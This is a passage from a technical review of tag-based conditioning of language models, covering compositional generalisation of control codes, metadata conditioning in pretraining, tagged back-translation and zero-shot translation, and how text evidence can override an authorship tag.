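The prefix model lost only one or two points, but its accuracy was already low. Even with all the news data, it hit the requested length band only 68% of the time, with three bands to choose from. The perplexity of the FUDGE variant's news text, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, rose from 12 to 57, which suggests that many outputs were barely readable. This isn't evidence against the product rule, because the variant relies on one classifier instead of multiplying separate estimates, and that classifier had never been trained on a command that combined that topic with a length.

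The test is also milder than the authorship case, where the documents themselves are missing from training. Zhang and colleagues left out the length labels but kept the articles, so the prefix model still trained on short sports reports.

They also removed one topic, which tests an unseen value rather than an unseen combination. The prefix model then wrote about the missing topic only 22% of the time, compared with 97% for the others. Extra news data on other topics raised this to 45%. Some requests for world news produced sports reports that named several countries. The command was in English, so the model had some idea of what "world" meant from pretraining. A tag with an arbitrary code would have given it no such information.

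Unseen pairings are harder in dialogue. *Seen to Unseen* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used conversations in which each reply has a label for its emotion and another for its act, such as informing or asking. Of the 24 possible pairs, 18 occurred in training and 6 only in the test. With CTRL-style control codes, accuracy fell from 71.3% on seen pairs to 67.3% on unseen ones for emotion, and from 43.2% to 33.5% for act. The original dialogue model, without any control, got the act right 27.8% of the time, so the act code helped very little on unseen pairs. Plain fine-tuning was slightly more accurate than the codes for act on unseen pairs, at 35.7%, but did worse on seen pairs. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that the codes overfit to the pairs in training.

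DCG, the paper's own method, lost only 0.4 points on emotion and 0.1 on act. It uses one small shared network to turn all the labels into a prompt, and it trains the model to assign the real reply a higher probability under its true labels than under a set with at least one label changed. Without this comparison in training, emotion accuracy on unseen pairs dropped from 70.7% to 60.4%.

A rival method learned a separate prompt for each label and joined them end to end. When plotted, the prompts for its 24 pairs of act and emotion collapsed into four clusters, one for each act, so the emotion hardly changed the prompt. If the same thing happened with a quality condition and an authorship tag, the output would reflect only one of them, even if the user had stated both clearly.

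### When more combinations are missing

Most of these tests left only a small share of the possible combinations out of training. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens when more are left out. Its benchmark, CompMCTG, has four collections of customer reviews, each labeled for two to four attributes, such as sentiment, topic and tense, giving 8 to 40 combinations.

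The Hold-Out split removes one combination from training, and the results are averaged over every possible choice. The ACD split (for "attribute compound divergence") removes half of the combinations, chosen so that the labels that occur together in the training half differ as much as possible from those in the test half. The Few-Shot split keeps only the smallest set of combinations that includes every label. Classifiers check each attribute of the generated text, and the score is the average accuracy. Each table cell gives the accuracy on seen combinations, then on unseen ones.

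| Method | Hold-Out | ACD | Few-Shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-style codes | 78.9% → 75.1% | 77.8% → 70.0% | 77.9% → 65.9% |
| Contrastive prefixes (trained jointly) | 83.8% → 80.4% | 81.2% → 69.8% | 79.9% → 57.6% |
| DCG | 79.7% → 76.7% | 78.4% → 67.7% | 78.9% → 59.3% |
| FUDGE | 59.4% → 42.1% | 57.2% → 41.5% | 58.0% → 40.9% |
| Distribution Lens (trained separately) | 84.8% → 55.6% | 85.5% → 49.5% | 87.8% → 51.5% |
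| LLaMA-2, five examples in the prompt | 62.6% → 40.8% | 63.0% → 42.1% | 62.8% → 43.0% |
| ChatGPT, five examples in the prompt | 56.6% → 49.2% | 57.1% → 49.8% | 56.6% → 49.5% |

Methods that learn all the attributes together lose three or four points when one combination is missing from training, and 12 to 22 when most are missing. The number of different combinations seen in training therefore matters a great deal, and *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) finds that for image generators it matters more than the size of the dataset.

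Distribution Lens trains its controllers one attribute at a time and combines them when it generates text. It has the highest accuracy on seen combinations but loses 29 points when one combination is missing from training. Each controller learns from data that lacks that combination, which would explain the drop. ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 were surely pretrained on every kind of review, but they still did worse on combinations missing from the prompt's examples, perhaps because they copied the examples too closely.

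Results also depend on how the experimenter picks the missing combinations. On one collection, control codes showed almost no loss when Zhong and colleagues removed a random half of the combinations, but a loss of over 5% when they used the ACD split. Random removal tends to leave each label with varied partners, so a good result on a random split is weak evidence about a pair like human and superhuman, which isn't missing at random.

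The average can also hide which attribute failed. A model that got the topic right every time but the sentiment right only 44% of the time would score 72%, the same as a model that got each right 72% of the time. The difference matters for an authorship tag because a user wants to know whether the model failed to match the tag or the quality level.

Zhong and colleagues think that models place an unseen combination next to a similar one from training. If the training data have positive sports texts only in the past tense, a model asked for one in the present tense writes it in the past tense. Their remedy, Meta-MCTG, makes a trial update on one batch of training examples, then tests the updated model on a second batch that recombines the labels of the first. The real update minimises the loss on both batches. This raised accuracy on unseen combinations in 94.4% of cases, by up to 3.6 points,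 which closes only part of the gap. The method can't work on the Few-Shot split, where the training data contain nothing to recombine. A corpus in which every human document is ordinary and every AI document is superb would have the same problem.

### Large instruction-tuned models

Nobody outside the developer knows which combinations a large commercial model has seen, so a clean held-out test is rarely possible. *Skill-Mix* (2023) instead uses requests so specific that they are unlikely to have been written before. It picks a few language skills at random from a list, adds an uncommon topic such as duelling or gardening, and asks for a short text on that topic that shows all the skills. There are about 75 million ways to pick five skills from a list of 100, even before choosing a topic. Larger models generally manage more skills at once. The theory behind the test predicts, under some assumptions,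 that a model ten times larger can combine roughly twice as many skills.

A model can fail such a test because it lacks one of the skills involved, not because it can't combine them. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) identifies two forms of argument, modus ponens and statistical syllogism, as skills at which Llama 3.2 3B, a small instruction-tuned model, was poor. A model that can't write a statistical syllogism will also fail to write one about gardening.

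Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, tested pairs that clearly do occur together. They asked three instruction-tuned models for text with a set level, from 0 to 4, of one quality such as humour, and GPT-4.1 ranked the results. A correlation of 1 means that the ranking matched the requested levels exactly, and 0 means no control. Then they asked for a second quality at the same time. These are the correlations for stories:

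| Model | Humour alone | Humour with persuasiveness | Clarity alone | Clarity with politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 11B | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

The pretraining data surely include plenty of funny and persuasive writing, so missing combinations can't explain these losses. Asking for two things at once causes some loss by itself. An experiment on human and superhuman tags should therefore compare that pair with other double requests. Otherwise, researchers will attribute to the pairing a drop that any second condition would have caused.

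Methods that work inside the network have the same problem. Steering changes a model's internal activations while it generates, usually by adding one vector for each attribute. This assumes that the vectors' effects add up, but *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attributes interfere with one another. Its alternative, which trains one classifier for all the attributes and follows the classifier's gradients, outperformed strong baselines in three model families. *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026) combined fine-tuned modules for sentiment and topic, with mixed results. Models built to control both attributes controlled each one less well than models built for that attribute alone.

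So the gap hasn't closed, at least in the open models that these studies tested, though it can be small, as Qwen's humour scores show. Labroo and colleagues' models have 14 billion parameters or fewer. The leading systems of 2026 are far larger and may well do better. However, better results on humour and persuasiveness would be weak evidence about a pair that never occurs together in the world.

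### Pairs that rarely go together

A film reviewer can write about the plot in a personal or an impersonal voice, and a customer can like or dislike almost anything. Authorship and quality are not as independent, because above some level, quality determines authorship. The closer a pair of attributes comes to one determining the other, the less the experiments on sentiment and topic apply to it.

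Two papers study the shortcuts that networks learn from such correlated data. *FAST* (2022) argues that a model relies less on the control code when the context already predicts the attribute, so it generalises badly to rare pairings of context and code. *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation* (2022) found that, on data in which the attribute and a confounding factor were strongly correlated, a method that models cause and effect controlled the attribute much better than ordinary conditional models.

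One collection in CompMCTG comes close to this structure. It has eight combinations of two sentiments and four kinds of review (films, tablets, cars and hotels). If the negative tablet reviews are removed, the model sees tablets only in positive reviews, just as a model might see top quality only in AI documents. On this collection's Hold-Out split, the accuracy of control codes fell from 80.6% to 71.8%, and that of contrastive prefixes from 83.9% to 71.9%. These drops are two to four times the average across all four collections.

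*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) is probably the closest published work to pairing "human" with "superhuman". They took pairs of a demographic group and an opinion from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Some pairs were incongruous, meaning that members of the group are less likely than others to hold the opinion, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. They asked seven models to write statements from the persona's point of view, and GPT-4 judged which side each statement supported.

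The models took the requested side 9.7 percentage points less often for incongruous personas than for congruous ones. For politics, they took it 75.9% of the time for incongruous personas and 92.5% for congruous ones. With no group in the prompt, the political figure was 91.6%, so the mismatched group caused nearly all of the loss. When the models failed, they often wrote what a typical member of the group would think instead of what the user had explicitly requested.

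Larger models had smaller gaps in some cases. With one fine-tuning method, the political gap was 24 points at 7 billion parameters and 9 at 70 billion, but for the Llama 2 chat models it was about 15 points at both sizes. GPT-3.5 had a gap of over 16 points on politics and almost none on race or gender.

An ideal predictor would not make most of these mistakes. If a liberal is described as supporting military spending, then that person supports it, and such people are common. Liu and colleagues found that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most associated with the other side. But when superhuman work carries a human tag, even an ideal predictor has good reason to doubt the tag. If models drift from a stated condition when the pair is merely unusual, it would be surprising if they held to it better when the pair doesn't occur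 at all.

Some combinations of control codes can't be satisfied by any text. Alhafni, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Text Generation with Fine-Grained Linguistic Control*, described 251 authors by their typical numbers of words, sentences, nouns, adverbs and so on, and fine-tuned models to write to such a description. They then changed one number and kept the rest. Some of the resulting descriptions must have been impossible, such as a much shorter text with as many nouns, verbs and adjectives as before. The model's success peaked at certain values and fell towards the extremes. They counted a success whenever the changed number moved in the right direction, so a model could succeed without matching the other numbers. Similarly, a model scored only on quality could succeed while ignoring the human tag.

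*FAST* proposes changing the training data until the attribute no longer depends on the context. If the data lacks reviews with a particular pairing of sentiment and topic, a developer can collect or write them. But the only way to supply examples that pair human authorship with superhuman quality is to tag machine-made text as human, which is the kind of false label that Hubinger and colleagues want kept out of the training data.

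## How well do tags learned in pretraining work?

Most of the models in those experiments were small and learned their codes from reviews, news stories or conversations. An authorship tag would have to go on documents of every kind throughout pretraining. Several groups have tagged pretraining data in this way, first with source addresses and later with quality scores and topics. Only one of the experiments below, in machine translation, tested a combination that was supposed to be absent from its training data.

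### Source addresses

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* describes a method called MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". MeCo puts the source site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. The loss covers only the document's own tokens, so the network reads the domain name but never has to predict it. In early trials, including the domain name in the loss slightly hurt the results. The cooldown is the last 10% of training, which uses documents without domain names.

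The developers trained 1.6-billion-parameter models on 160 billion tokens and gave them ten multiple-choice tests, with five solved examples before each question and no web address. The standard model averaged 55.7% and the MeCo model 56.7%. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so training with addresses cut the data needed by a third. The gain was 0.2 points for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.6 points for models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each figure comes from a single training run. To estimate the noise, the developers repeated the last tenth of the standard run on different data, and the averages stayed within 0.2 points of one another. This estimate omits any variation from the first nine tenths.

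The cooldown was essential. A model that saw an address before every document until the end of training averaged only 50.3%, and its score on a test of common sense fell from 64.8% to 37.2%. It had read as much text as the standard model, but the test questions, unlike its training documents, didn't begin with an address. So a network can learn to use some of what it knows only when a tag is present. If a network tied its best skills to the AI tag in this way, it wouldn't use them when a user asked for superb work under the human tag.

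### Invented addresses and random ones

MeCo's developers also made up a suitable web address for each test and put it in front of the questions, without tuning it to improve the score. For OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, they chose www.factquizmaster.com. With these addresses, the MeCo model's average over all ten tests rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the standard model's rose from 55.7% to 55.8%.

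These gains are small, and the two models' scores often changed by similar amounts on individual tests. On OpenBookQA, the MeCo model gained 0.4 points and the standard model 0.2, a difference of a question or two. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the address www.factcheckfun.com raised the MeCo model's score by 1.6 points and the standard model's by 1.9. Ordinary web text contains many addresses, so a standard model can also make some use of one.

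Real addresses had larger effects. Without solved examples, the MeCo model answered 54.7% of the common-sense questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and fell to 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The six-point gain appears under the invented factquizmaster.com in the paper's introduction, but under the real Fact Monster address in its results table.

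Even so, an invented address can work. No training document carried it, so the network can't have learned which group of pages it stands for. Its effect has to come from its wording, since words like "fact" and "quiz" occur in real addresses and in ordinary English. Scrambling the training addresses into strings like 7dsjuj3a-olp0 left the MeCo model's average at 56.7%, since the strings still grouped each site's pages. But a *new* random string has no meaningful wording, so it would give the network no useful information. This is a fairly safe inference, but the developers only measured how random strings affected learning and didn't try to steer the output with them.

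An authorship tag written in English would have the same advantage over an arbitrary token in a new combination, but its words can also have unwanted associations. In ordinary text, "superhuman" probably describes comic-book heroes and athletes more often than mathematics papers, so a quality label that uses the word could easily produce the wrong kind of writing.

### Quality scores and topics

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* did not reproduce MeCo's gain. It trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. On nine tests with five solved examples, the MeCo version averaged 46.7%, the same as standard training. Mixing pages with and without addresses throughout training, instead of saving the pages without addresses for the end, raised the average to 47.8%. The paper suggests that differences in data, models or testing software may explain the mismatch. It found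 no benefit from addresses when the tests had no solved examples.

Quality scores didn't help in that study, perhaps because they were very coarse. A classifier had graded each page from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the dataset kept only pages that rounded to 3 or more. The tag therefore had only three possible values, or at most 1.6 bits of information per page. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, used the same setup but kept one more digit, so a page could score 37 or 42 instead of 4. They also replaced a fixed list of topics with free-form descriptions that a language model wrote for each page. For some of their models, the tag came after the document instead of before it, so the model had to predict the tag. The table gives the average score on the nine tests, where standard training got 46.7%.

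| Tag | Before the document | After the document |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Quality score, 3 levels | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Quality score, with a decimal place | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Topic and format, fixed list | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3% | 47.3% |

The finer quality scores worked nearly as well as addresses. These differences are all around one point or less, and Fan and colleagues averaged three runs only for the versions that beat standard training, so a version that did badly on its first run, like the one with coarse scores placed before the document, may have done so by chance.

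Another result supports the earlier guess that a model can infer quality from the text. Fan and colleagues put the same five blank tokens in front of every document, so the tokens carried no information. The model still improved to 47.1%, and it paid less attention to one of the five tokens when the document was high-quality.

Combining two tags didn't add their benefits together. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the address alone gave 47.8%, but the address plus the coarse quality score gave 46.1%, below standard training. When Fan and colleagues combined the address with the finer quality score, their model learned faster at first but ended up about level with standard training. These tests measured general ability with the tags left off, so they don't show whether a user could control both attributes at once. They suggest, though, that adding a quality tag to an authorship tag could reduce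 the benefit of either.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* also tested whether a quality tag can be used to request better text. The model trained with coarse scores continued 50 health prompts and 50 history prompts, and GPT-4o rated the results out of 10. Asking for the top score, "5", left the health rating at 8.20 and raised the history rating from 5.36 to 5.67, a gain about the size of the variation between repeated evaluations. The tag had more effect when guidance, a method covered in a later section, was set to a strength above 1. No page in the data scored below 3, so "5" had little to contrast with.

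### When the tag is missing

The MeCo model trained without a cooldown did badly on untagged questions. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* looked for the cause in an artificial language, where the experimenters knew what each tag meant. They built sentences in five steps, with a choice of two sets of rules at each step, which makes 32 possible grammars. A tag could indicate which rules applied at the first step, the first three steps or all five. Half of the training sentences had tags, and the rest had blanks where the tags would be.

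The experimenters then gave each model the start of an untagged sentence and checked whether its continuation was grammatical. The table gives the share of grammatical continuations.

| Steps named by the tag in training | 5-token start | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

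The study explains this with the hidden property $j$, here the choice of grammar. To continue an untagged text $x$ with $y$, a model has to cover every grammar it might be in:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_j p(y \mid x, j)\, p(j \mid x)$$

Tags make it easy to learn how to continue a text once the grammar is known, but they give less practice at working out the grammar from the text. In models trained with three or five tags, simple classifiers trained to identify the grammar from the network's internal activations did no better than chance after five tokens. The gap largely closed by 50 to 100 tokens.

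The models' losses are hard to reconcile with this effect. With the tags left off, all the models predicted the next token about equally well, with losses at each position differing by no more than 0.0005. Sentences in this language have between 32 and 243 tokens. A model that put 1% of its probability on ungrammatical tokens would make errors in most 100-token sentences, but its loss would also rise by about 0.01, 20 times the largest difference. The study doesn't explain how one model could generate 81% grammatical sentences and another 0% when their losses were nearly equal, so the size of this effect needs a second test.

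Fan and colleagues found the opposite for longer texts. They trained classifiers to identify which of 13 journalists wrote a *Guardian* article from a network's activations after up to 100 tokens. Networks trained with addresses or free topic descriptions did best, and those with standard training did worst. This is compatible with the grammar study, whose tagged models catch up within 100 tokens. A tag can therefore make a network better at recognising a writer's style, though telling 13 journalists apart is a different task from telling people from machines.

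None of these pretraining studies held out a combination of tags. MeCo's documents had one tag each, and an invented address tests an unseen value, not an unseen combination. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* and *Beyond URLs* included runs with two or more tags, but those runs used whatever pairs the corpus contained. In the grammar study, all 32 grammars occurred equally often. Training on 31 of them and asking for the last would have been easy, and would have shown whether a network can combine tags it learned separately.

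### Good and bad tokens

The closest thing to a quality condition in pretraining is in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, by Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023). They wanted a model that doesn't produce insults, private data or untidy code, without throwing away the training text that contains them. They split documents into sentences, or into lines for code, and scored each segment with an automatic checker. They put a "good" token before every segment that scored above a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest, then started with the good token when generating text. They found that tagging each segment worked substantially better than tagging whole documents.

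Korbak and colleagues' models were tiny even for 2023, with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens of training data. On a scale where 0 is harmless and 1 is certainly toxic, the standard model's output averaged 0.0141 and the tagged model's 0.0011, about 13 times lower. The tag also reduced toxic output when the researchers searched for prompts that would provoke it. Code style was the only area where removing the bad text from the training data worked better than tagging it.

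The same checker scored the training data and the output, so the tokens may have taught the model to satisfy the checker as well as to be polite. A "good" token also marks both sentences that barely passed and the best sentence in the corpus, so a user can't ask for anything better than a pass.

In Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), the model could not output either token during generation on the toxicity and private-data tasks, which stopped it from switching itself to "bad" halfway through a text. The thesis conjectures that the tagged models did slightly worse on a test of general ability because the test used text without tokens, which the models had never seen. This fits MeCo's results without the cooldown.

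MeCo's developers ran the same toxicity test with a different kind of tag, Wikipedia's address, at the start of the text. It made both the MeCo model and the model trained without tags less toxic, although the effect was larger for the MeCo model. So an ordinary address can work as a crude quality condition even in a model trained without tags.

Korbak and colleagues report a result that is encouraging for the human tag. Their tagged model did about as well on ability tests as a standard model, although some of its training text was tagged with the bad token. They argue that the network learned from this text without learning to imitate it under the good token. Similarly, a user who wants superb human work hopes that the model will use skills learned from AI documents under the human tag, without the AI style.

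Insults are fairly easy to separate from general knowledge because polite documents also contain plenty of general knowledge. Superb work is much harder to separate from AI style if only AI documents are superb. Korbak and colleagues couldn't test the harder case because each of their models had one tag with two values, and no combination was missing.

### Tags for machine-made sentences

Tagged back-translation, which Caswell and colleagues introduced in 2019, has the longest record of use of any authorship tagging method. In training, only the machine-made input sentences carry the tag. When the system is in use, people type their own sentences without a tag, so its absence marks the input as human-written.

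Other teams' gains vary. *The USYD-JD Speech Translation System for IWSLT 2021* (2021) reports a gain of 1.9 points in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019), which proposes a rival method, reports a similar gain of 1.88 points from the tag for English–German. For English–Vietnamese, the tag gained 0.3 points or lost 0.23, depending on how the paper computed the baseline.

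*No Language Left Behind* found that separate tags for sentence pairs found on the web, pairs made by a neural translator and pairs made by an older statistical one worked better than one shared tag. Each kind of machine makes its own mistakes, so a single "AI" tag would combine groups that a network can usefully tell apart.

In all these systems, the tag marks only text that the model reads. *Enhanced back-translation for low resource neural machine translation using self-training* (2020) instead tagged machine-made sentences that the model had to learn to produce, which is closer to tagging documents by author. Adding these sentences raised BLEU by more than 10 points, but tagging them gave no significant further gain. None of these experiments held out a combination of tags, because each used only one tag, which marked a sentence's origin.

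### A combination that translation data lack

Translated text tends to use simpler and more explicit wording than text written directly in the language, a pattern linguists call "translationese". Riley, Caswell and colleagues (2019) tried to remove it with a tag in *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*. Translation models train on pairs of sentences, and if the English sentence in a pair is an original, the French one is a translation of it. Translating an English article into natural French would require original text on both sides, which no pair has, so collecting more pairs wouldn't help.

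Riley and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real French news from machine translations of English news. They used it to tag 41 million English–French pairs by whether the French looked natural, and 47% did. They then gave the translation model original English text and asked for natural French.

| | BLEU | Accuracy of meaning, rated on a 6-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Model without tags | 43.9 | 4.51 |
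| Tagged model, translated style requested | 44.6 | 4.67 |
| Tagged model, natural style requested | 41.5 | 4.72 |

BLEU fell when the model was asked for natural French, probably because the reference translations are themselves translationese. French speakers mildly preferred the natural version, though they often disagreed. They found it more fluent than the untagged model's output in 31.9% of comparisons and less fluent in 26.6%, and called the rest ties. Compared with the same model's translated style, they found it more fluent in 30.7% and less fluent in 24.2%. The two styles did not differ significantly in how well they preserved meaning, but both did better than the untagged model. The tag seems to have worked without lowering quality.

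The German result was much worse. Asking for natural German with the same kind of classifier cut BLEU from 36.3 to 28.3. Riley and colleagues suspect that their 5 million German pairs were too few to split in two. They collected human ratings only for French, so the German output may have been better than its score suggests, but probably not by enough to account for the whole 8-point drop.

The combination may not have been completely absent from training either. The French classifier scored 0.81 on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, so it must have tagged some translations as natural French. Each of these mistakes paired original English with the natural tag, the combination that Riley and colleagues meant to keep out of training. An ideal predictor given this combination would imitate the mislabeled translations, which were so fluent that the classifier labeled them as originals.

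That is a good outcome for a translator, since the user wants French that reads like an original and doesn't care whether it is one. With a human tag on superhuman work, the same mechanism would produce the kind of AI writing that a collector mistakes for human. That would satisfy a user who only wants the style, but a user who chose the tag to avoid an AI author would get one that is hard to recognise.

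## Which wins when the tag and the text disagree?

The tag appears at the top of the document, and every later token gives the network more evidence about who is writing. If a document tagged human reads like a language model's output, each sentence makes it slightly more likely that the collector mislabeled it. At some point an ideal predictor should stop relying on the tag, and a short calculation shows when.

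### Adding up the evidence

A nat is a unit of evidence on a natural-logarithm scale. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and 6.9 nats multiply them by 1,000. Nats are convenient because the evidence from successive tokens simply adds up. Let $\varepsilon$ be the label error rate. After $n$ tokens of a document tagged human, the log odds of an AI author are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid \text{tag}, x_{\le n})}{P(\text{human} \mid \text{tag}, x_{\le n})} = \log\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, \text{AI})}{p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, \text{human})}$$

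The tag contributes the term with $\varepsilon$, which is −6.9 nats if 0.1% of human tags are wrong. Each token then adds a term that is positive if an AI is more likely than a human to write that token at that point.

Suppose the average token favours an AI author by 0.05 nats, meaning an AI would be about 5% more likely than a human to write it. After 140 tokens, or roughly 100 words, the evidence from the text adds up to 7 nats, just enough to outweigh the tag. After 200 tokens, an AI author is 22 times as likely as a human one, despite the tag. The table gives the number of tokens at which the odds are even.

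| Label error rate | Worth of the tag | 0.01 nats per token | 0.05 nats per token | 0.2 nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 nats | 460 | 92 | 23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 691 | 138 | 35 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 nats | 921 | 184 | 46 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 nats | 1,382 | 276 | 69 |

Cutting the label error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of tokens it takes to outweigh the tag. A quality condition can outweigh the tag before the document has any text. The rare quality in the earlier example is 10,000 times as common among AI documents, so it adds 9.2 nats of evidence for AI authorship.

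Repeating the tag wouldn't help with an ideal predictor, because ten copies of one collector's judgement provide no more evidence than one. Ten separate judgements would provide more, which may be partly why Korbak and colleagues got better results from scoring each sentence than from scoring whole documents.

An ideal predictor that writes the entire document itself doesn't drift away from the tag. In 99.9% of runs it writes as a human, and the resulting text is further evidence of a human author. Averaged over many runs, the probability it gives to an AI author stays at 0.1%, however long the documents get. A drift toward machine-like text must therefore have another source. A user might put the human tag above a draft that an AI wrote and ask for the next page. Or the network might imitate people imperfectly, so that its own habits accumulate as evidence against the tag. The more the text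 reads like a machine's, the more the network predicts a machine author, so the error grows.

The calculation fails for a network that treats tags as certain. With $\varepsilon$ at zero, the tag counts for infinitely many nats, so the network never switches, even after pages of obvious machine prose. Training could produce such a network, because if the tag matches the text in every training document, allowing for a wrong tag never lowers the loss. A network might also fail in the opposite way and drop the tag long before the evidence justifies it, since nearby words usually predict the next token much better than a tag hundreds of tokens back.

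### Reading the network's trust in a tag

A developer can check which of these a network does by running the conditional formula backwards. Keskar and colleagues did this with CTRL's control codes. Instead of asking which text goes with a code, they asked which code $c$ goes best with a given text $x$:

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\, p(c)$$

The network computes $p(x \mid c)$ by scoring the same text $x$ under each code $c$. Keskar and colleagues gave every code the same prior $p(c)$, because weighting codes by their share of the training data favoured the largest sources too heavily. The method attributed the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet to Project Gutenberg and a sentence about a landlord suing over unpaid rent to a legal advice forum.

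Adding a full stop to a sentence changed which sources ranked highest. For "Global warming is a lie" without a full stop, the top source was a forum for simple explanations, and the conspiracy forum wasn't among the top three. With the full stop, the top two were forums for unpopular opinions and conspiracies. Adding a full stop to "Global warming is a real phenomenon" changed the top source from the explanations forum to general web pages. Five or six words carry so little evidence that one more token can reorder the list. The full stop may be a real clue to the source, because forums may differ in how their users punctuate. Keskar and colleagues list the sources without probabilities, so the leading ones may have been nearly tied. They also warn that the method measures similarity of language, not truth.

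The same method can measure how much a network trusts a human tag. Score a long AI-written text under the AI tag and under the human tag, and take the difference between the two log probabilities. Let $p_A$ and $p_H$ be the probabilities of the text from an AI and from a human. If a share $\varepsilon$ of human tags is wrong, an ideal predictor computes

$$p(x \mid \text{human tag}) = (1-\varepsilon)\, p_H(x) + \varepsilon\, p_A(x) \ge \varepsilon\, p_A(x)$$

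If the AI tags are all correct, the difference can therefore never exceed $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is 6.9 nats for an error rate of 0.1%. At 0.05 nats per token, it would be 3.0 nats after 60 tokens, 6.3 after 140 and 6.9 after 400, by which point it has leveled off. For a network that treats the tag as certain, it would reach 20 nats after 400 tokens and keep growing. The height of the plateau shows the error rate that the network acts on, which may differ from the rate the collector believes. A plateau would also appear if the tag's influence faded with distance, so a developer should check that the plateau rises after training on cleaner labels.

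### Translators that write in the wrong language

Machine translation has the best measurements of a conflict between a tag and a text. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained one network on several language pairs and put a token before each source sentence to name the target language. The network had to recognise the source language from the words alone. They then asked it to translate between two languages that were never paired in the training data, which researchers call zero-shot translation.

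A model trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish scored 21.6 BLEU on Portuguese to Spanish. Adding the reverse directions raised this to 24.8. Translating in two steps through English scored 30.9, and a model trained directly on Portuguese–Spanish pairs scored 31.5. For Spanish to Japanese, two less similar languages, zero-shot translation scored 9.1 and translating through English scored 18.0. A low BLEU score alone could mean either a clumsy translation or one in the wrong language.

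Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation*, also measured how often the output was in the requested language. Their 55 million sentence pairs covered 100 languages, with English on one side of every pair, which left 9,702 directions without any training data. They tested these zero-shot directions among Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German and Russian. A standard network wrote in the requested language 36% of the time, compared with 85% for translation in two steps through English. Asked to turn French into German, it sometimes copied the French sentence unchanged, and once produced a jumble of French and English. A network more than twice the size, with extra parts for each language, got the language right 48% of the time, so a lack of capacity was not the main problem.

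### Why the tag loses

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation via Ignoring Spurious Correlations*, had found a cause a year earlier. In one of their training sets, every French, Spanish or German sentence had a translation into English and no other language. A network could therefore learn that French input means English output, and would need the tag only when the input was English. Researchers call this kind of pattern a spurious correlation, and a network that relies on it gets as low a loss as one that uses the tag.

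Gu and colleagues tracked the mutual information between the source language and the output language, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other. It would be zero if the tag alone determined the output language. As mutual information rose during training, zero-shot BLEU fell. At first, the model translated one Russian sentence into Chinese, as requested. Later in training, English words appeared in the translation, and eventually it was entirely in English.

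Performance on the trained pairs kept improving while this happened. Networks with slightly different training settings scored about equally on the trained pairs, yet one failed completely on the zero-shot pairs. A developer who tracks only the loss, or tests only combinations in the data, wouldn't see the tag losing its effect.

### Training fixes

Gu and colleagues tried two ways to make the network depend on the tag. In one, they pretrained the half of the network that writes the output with the source sentence replaced by zeros, so only the tag indicated the language. In the other, they used back-translation to generate synthetic sentence pairs for all the missing directions. The table gives average BLEU for the zero-shot directions in three collections of text.

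| | European Parliament (4 languages) | IWSLT (5 languages) | United Nations (4 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 29.4 | 17.0 | 15.0 |
| Pretrained output half | 32.6 | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| Synthetic pairs | 33.4 | 24.3 | 37.1 |
| Two steps through English | 31.5 | 22.3 | 37.6 |
| Real pairs for every direction | 34.4 | 24.8 | 36.8 |

Pretraining closed about two thirds of the gap to a model trained on real data for every direction, although it supplied none of the missing pairs. It only gave the network a period when it had to rely on the tag. A developer with authorship tags could try something similar by leaving the quality score off a large share of the documents, so that the network often has to get the style from the authorship tag.

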